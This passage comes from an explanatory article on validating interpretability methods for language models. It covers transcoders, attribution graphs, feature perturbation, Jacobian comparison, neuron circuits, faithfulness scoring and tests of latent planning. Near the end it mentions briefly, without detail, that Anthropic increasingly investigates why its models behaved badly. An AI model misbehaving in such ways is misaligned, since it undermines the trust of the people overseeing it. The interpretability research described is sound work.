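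Only knock-on effects, such as B's effect on a third feature, depend on how the original MLPs respond. The 0.72 figure combines pairs with strong direct edges and pairs that mainly interact through other features, so a separate figure for the second group would be more informative. Stronger evidence is that influence scores, which include indirect paths, were better than direct edges alone at predicting how much disabling a feature would change the model's output.

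A replacement model can predict the correct knock-on effect of disabling a feature even when it computes that effect by a shortcut. In Lange and colleagues' Boolean network, the lookup feature for a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1 writes 1 to e, g and i. In the original network, subtracting the feature's contribution to the first layer's output sets e and g to 0, so the second layer computes i = ReLU(0 − 1) = 0. Disabling the feature in the lookup table also gives i = 0, although only the original network uses e and g to compute i. The two models give different results only if someone changes e or g separately. Perturbing the residual stream directly can therefore expose shortcuts that disabling features does not.

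### Choosing where and how hard to push

A cross-layer feature writes to many layers. Subtracting its contribution from each one as the model runs could count the same effect twice, because layer 3's output, for example, may already reflect the change in layer 2. Ameisen and colleagues therefore fix the MLP outputs over a range of layers, choosing the range that lowers the answer's logit the most.

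That choice makes a drop easier to find. Suppose a feature has no role, and in each of five ranges, disabling it is equally likely to raise or lower the logit. If the ranges were independent, at least one would show a drop 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). Real ranges overlap, so the figure is lower. A fair comparison would still use the largest drop that an unrelated feature produces over the same ranges. The choice affects the changes in intermediate features less, because the researchers chose the range by its effect on the logit.

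They also chose how strongly to perturb the features. Setting a feature to zero often changes the answer very little, so they usually reverse its activation instead. In the "DAG" example, reversing the "say _A" group, which contains only one feature, had a minor effect, and they had to multiply its activation by −5 to see a clear one. They suspect that strong perturbations are necessary because their features capture only part of each mechanism. But as with the memorised licence, a strong perturbation may also change the answer by acting along a direction that the model was not using.

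The graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate routes for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features changed the model's answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, as separate routes would suggest, and the 8 is what we would get by adding 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports the two routes but not a detailed account of how the model computes the last digit.

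### Which features correspond to something in the model

Perturbations start from whatever features a transcoder has. Shabalin and Piotrowski asked whether those features correspond to anything in the MLP. They call a feature a "neuron feature" if its read and write directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron. They count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. They examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

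Neuron features are a minority of each dictionary, but they are active more than ten times as often as other features. In the late layers of the Gemma models, their share of the dictionary rises from 5.9% in the smallest model to 37.1% in the largest, and their share of all activations rises from 58% to 83%. In Gemma 3 4B, they are almost absent from the early layers. For all but one transcoder, they make up at least 40% of the attribution graph nodes in the last third of the layers.

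Shabalin and Piotrowski then compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's by treating each as a long list of numbers and calculating their cosine similarity. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3. Each active feature adds a matrix to the transcoder's Jacobian, formed from the direction it reads and the direction it writes. Neuron features alone gave the same similarity, while all the other features together gave only 0.05.

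A similarity of 0.3 is low, but a sparse model cannot be expected to reach 1. Suppose an MLP's Jacobian were the sum of 1,000 equally large, mutually perpendicular parts, and a sparse model reproduced 90 of them exactly and left out the rest. The similarity would be √(90 ÷ 1,000) = 0.3. A model that reproduced many more parts badly could have the same similarity. Olah warned, when he proposed Jacobian matching as a training remedy, that a perfect match may not be desirable.

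It is also unsurprising that neuron features match well, since the MLP's Jacobian is built from the directions its neurons read and write. It is more striking that the other features add so little. Their contribution to the output may be accurate on the training text, but they don't respond to small changes as the MLP does. Olah's memorising feature showed the same difference in a toy network.

### Training the same transcoder twice

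If a feature reflects something in the model, training should find it again from a different random start. On one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder had a feature with similar read and write directions (cosine similarities above 0.7).

| Features in the dictionary | Recurring features | Share of the dictionary | Recurring features that are neuron features |
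|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | about 30% | 78% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 48% |

A dictionary about 30 times larger had only slightly more than twice as many recurring features. The largest dictionary had about 20,480 of them, which is the number of neurons in the layer if each neuron's positive and negative directions are counted separately. In this type of transcoder, features that did not match a neuron also tended to stay close to their random starting directions, while features that matched one moved away. In a second type, most active features of both kinds moved away, so this part of the result depends on the training method.

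Recurrence is only a rough guide to whether a feature is real. Two transcoders may split the same concept differently, so a real feature in one may have no single match in the other. Spurious features may also recur, because both transcoders are trained with the same objective on similar text. If a repeated passage leads one to learn a memorising feature, the other may learn it too.

### Why better reconstruction was not better replacement

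Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether reproducing an MLP's output more accurately makes transcoders better replacements than a small selection of the MLP's own neurons. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP, typically around 50, and trained a linear map to correct the combined output. The resulting model left much more of the MLP's output unexplained than transcoders did, but its predictions were closer to the original model's.

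Both results can be true because reconstruction error counts every direction in the output equally, while the model's predictions depend only on the directions that later layers use. A transcoder can therefore lower its error by reproducing details that don't affect those predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

However, they trained the linear map partly to match the model's predictions, which ordinary transcoder training does not do. Lindsey and colleagues' GPT-2 transcoders also predicted better after extra training to match the model's predictions. The comparison therefore shows that reconstruction error is a poor measure of replacement quality, but it does not show that neurons are better units.

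Transcoders did better at finding narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it, then looked at the text that most strongly activated them. The feature's text contained the phrase 76% of the time, and the neuron's almost never did. But a feature that detects a phrase may reflect a regularity in the text rather than a quantity the model computes with, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model represents such concepts. Their Jacobian test covers only small changes and per-layer transcoders, so it doesn't show how the other features behave under the larger interventions researchers use to test graphs.

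### Circuits made of neurons

If many of the features that recur are neurons, researchers might not need transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues compared their transcoders with neurons, ignoring weakly active neurons, and found the neurons substantially worse on every measure. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues argue that many earlier comparisons used the wrong part of the MLP, with each number in its output treated as a unit. Neurons are more natural units because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each one separately before mixing them into the output.

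Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with prompts such as "The parents", which the model should continue with "are" rather than "is". They ranked the components using 300 pairs of prompts per task and tested the resulting circuits on 40 new pairs. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of MLP outputs.

The new ranking method freezes attention, normalisation and part of each neuron's nonlinearity, so that one backward pass gives every neuron's contribution. With this method, about 200 neurons were enough for a near-perfect circuit faithfulness score, and disabling them removed nearly all of the behaviour. Circuits made from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

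The frozen model only helps to choose the neurons. Arora and colleagues score each circuit in the original model, using the model's own neurons, so there is no reconstruction error and no gap between replacement and original. But the effects of neurons can cancel too, and someone still has to work out what the 200 neurons do before they explain anything. For a task that goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, the researchers did find small groups of neurons for particular steps, such as identifying the state, and could change the answer by altering them.

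In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further and argues that a network's own neurons are its legible building blocks. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and attributes the apparent jumble in an early image model mostly to its architecture and to weak tools rather than superposition. Shabalin and Piotrowski's results only partly support the claim that neurons are legible. The text that activated neurons most strongly was about as easy to interpret as the text for transcoder features, but neurons did worse across their full range of activations.

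Researchers can also check transcoders against neurons when they already know how a computation works. Earlier work found neurons in GPT-2 Small that compare years. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", these neurons lower the logits of endings below 11 and raise those above it, and this cutoff moves with the first year. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports that a CLT trained on this model found relevant features, but that these features worked differently from the neurons.

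The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" favoured endings above 12 whatever the first year was, so it could promote 62 even after 1790. Another was active only when the first year ended in a number from 6 to 14. Many narrow features like the second could still produce the right comparison together, as a lookup table does. But someone who saw only the graph for 1711 could easily think the first feature was comparing endings with 11, when it always favoured large endings.

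### When the worse circuit scores higher

Tests on the original model have their own weakness, because disabling most of the network changes the inputs to the parts that remain. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues studied how this affects circuit faithfulness scores. They ran four discovery methods on four tasks with published circuits and compared circuits of equal size from the same method. The score measured how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. To decide which circuit was really better, they counted how often each gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts. For the task about years, they counted correct answers instead.

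When the disabled connections were filled in with values from other prompts, the score usually didn't mislead. The worse circuit got the higher score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, and choosing it in those cases would have lost an average of only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points.

Setting the disabled connections to zero was much riskier than giving them values from other prompts. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made new circuits by replacing some components of the published ones. On the task about years, the worse circuit scored higher in 4.4% of pairs with values from other prompts and in 53.4% with zeros. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the higher-scoring circuit was worse by 25.5 points on average.

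To test whether the altered inputs were responsible, they took 100 pairs of circuits that the score had ranked wrongly on both sets of prompts. Without changing the circuits, they gave both circuits in each pair some of the signals that the intact model would have supplied. In 96 pairs, restoring some set of signals made the better circuit score higher, on the original prompts and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the possible groups of connections was enough.

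This is good evidence that altered inputs can determine which circuit scores higher. It is weaker evidence that restoring signals makes the score more accurate, because the researchers tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair and counted a pair if any set worked. Restoring signals in pairs that were already ranked correctly would show whether doing so tends to favour the better circuit or just reshuffles the ranking. Their measure of which circuit is better also relies on values from other prompts, so it too comes from a disturbed model.

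These circuits were made of whole components rather than transcoder features, but the lesson applies to attribution graphs too. Disabling a feature also puts the rest of the model in an unusual state, and self-repair can result.

A test also needs a baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. Standard analyses found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because they did not correct for the large number of comparisons. Many interpretability methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

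### A claim with conditions it could fail

Hanna and Ameisen took this approach in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", Qwen-3 14B continues with "an", which is right if the next word is "accountant". The attribution graph contains features for "accountant" that activate features for saying "a" or "an". This looks like planning, but the model might contain information about "accountant" without using it to choose the article.

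They therefore set two conditions for planning. A model's representation of the planned word must cause the model both to produce that word later and to choose earlier words that fit it. To test the second condition, they disabled the planning features on prompts where a model had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. When the right article was "an", disabling the features made it less likely and strengthening them made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", which is more common and which the models favour anyway. Strengthening random features did not make the right article more likely.

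The planning features work largely through other features, as the graph suggests. A simpler explanation would be that the "accountant" features promote "an" directly. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features again but prevented all other features from responding. The effects were much weaker, and strengthening the features now did harm as often as it helped. The method did not guarantee this result, as it does when testing a single edge.

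The second condition did fail on another task. Anthropic researchers had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a couplet's rhyme in advance and writes the second line to lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen found rhyme features at the end of the first line in Qwen-3 models and replaced them with features for a different rhyme. The largest model they steered then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% success for ordinary rhymes, so it met the first condition.

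To test whether the rest of the line prepared for the new rhyme, they removed the last word from lines written with and without steering. They then had the model complete both sets of lines while steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often for both sets, so the words written under steering did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than those written without it.

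The negative result is less certain than the positive one, because the automatic search missed some rhyme features. Still, the rhyme features in the graph could easily have suggested planning like Haiku's, but the experiment gave the researchers a reason to reject that account.

### Graphs as hypotheses

Ameisen and colleagues use their graphs to generate hypotheses about specific mechanisms, such as "feature A activates feature B, which makes this word more likely", and then test those hypotheses on the original model. They describe their tests as coarse, because they usually change whole groups of features and check only the direction of the effect. Ideally, they write, researchers could predict how changing any feature at any layer would affect any other feature.

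Treating a graph as a list of hypotheses answers much of the criticism of replacement models, since a hypothesis does not have to be true to be worth testing. But the list may be incomplete. Testing the routes in a graph can show that some are wrong, but it will not reveal a suppressed feature or a route through attention that nobody thought to test.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand models fully through interpretable components and their interactions, but has since shifted to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Anthropic increasingly needs to investigate why its models have behaved badly.

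Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, according to the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Both changes make it more important to know whether an attribution graph is good enough for a particular purpose, though neither shows that such graphs are wrong.

### Which test detects which failure

No single test covers all the failures that can make an attribution graph misleading.

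| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare outputs or reconstruction error | Computation that the transcoder fails to reproduce | A different mechanism with the same outputs |
| Calculate completeness and replacement scores | Influence that comes from error nodes | Shortcuts, and causes that act through attention patterns |
| Disable a feature and let later layers respond | Chains that break after the first step | Shortcuts, and features whose loss the model makes up for |
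| Disable a feature and hold others fixed | A direct effect that another pathway cancels | Errors in the later steps of a chain |
| Change an intermediate value in both models | Shortcuts that skip that value | Differences elsewhere in the model or on other prompts |
| Compare Jacobians | Memorising features that respond wrongly to small changes | Differences that appear only after larger changes |
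| Retrain from a new random start | Features that depend on the starting point | Errors that training produces every time |
| Prune at several thresholds | Edges whose inclusion depends on the cut-off | Errors in the calculated weights |
| Compare related prompts | Features that are suppressed on one prompt | Features that are inactive on all the prompts |
| Trace or unfreeze attention | Causes that change where the model attends | Causes hidden in error nodes |
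| Change the members of a supernode separately | Opposing effects within the group | Two concepts merged into one feature |
| Score a circuit with everything else disabled | Missing parts that the behaviour needs | Whether the intact model relies on the circuit |
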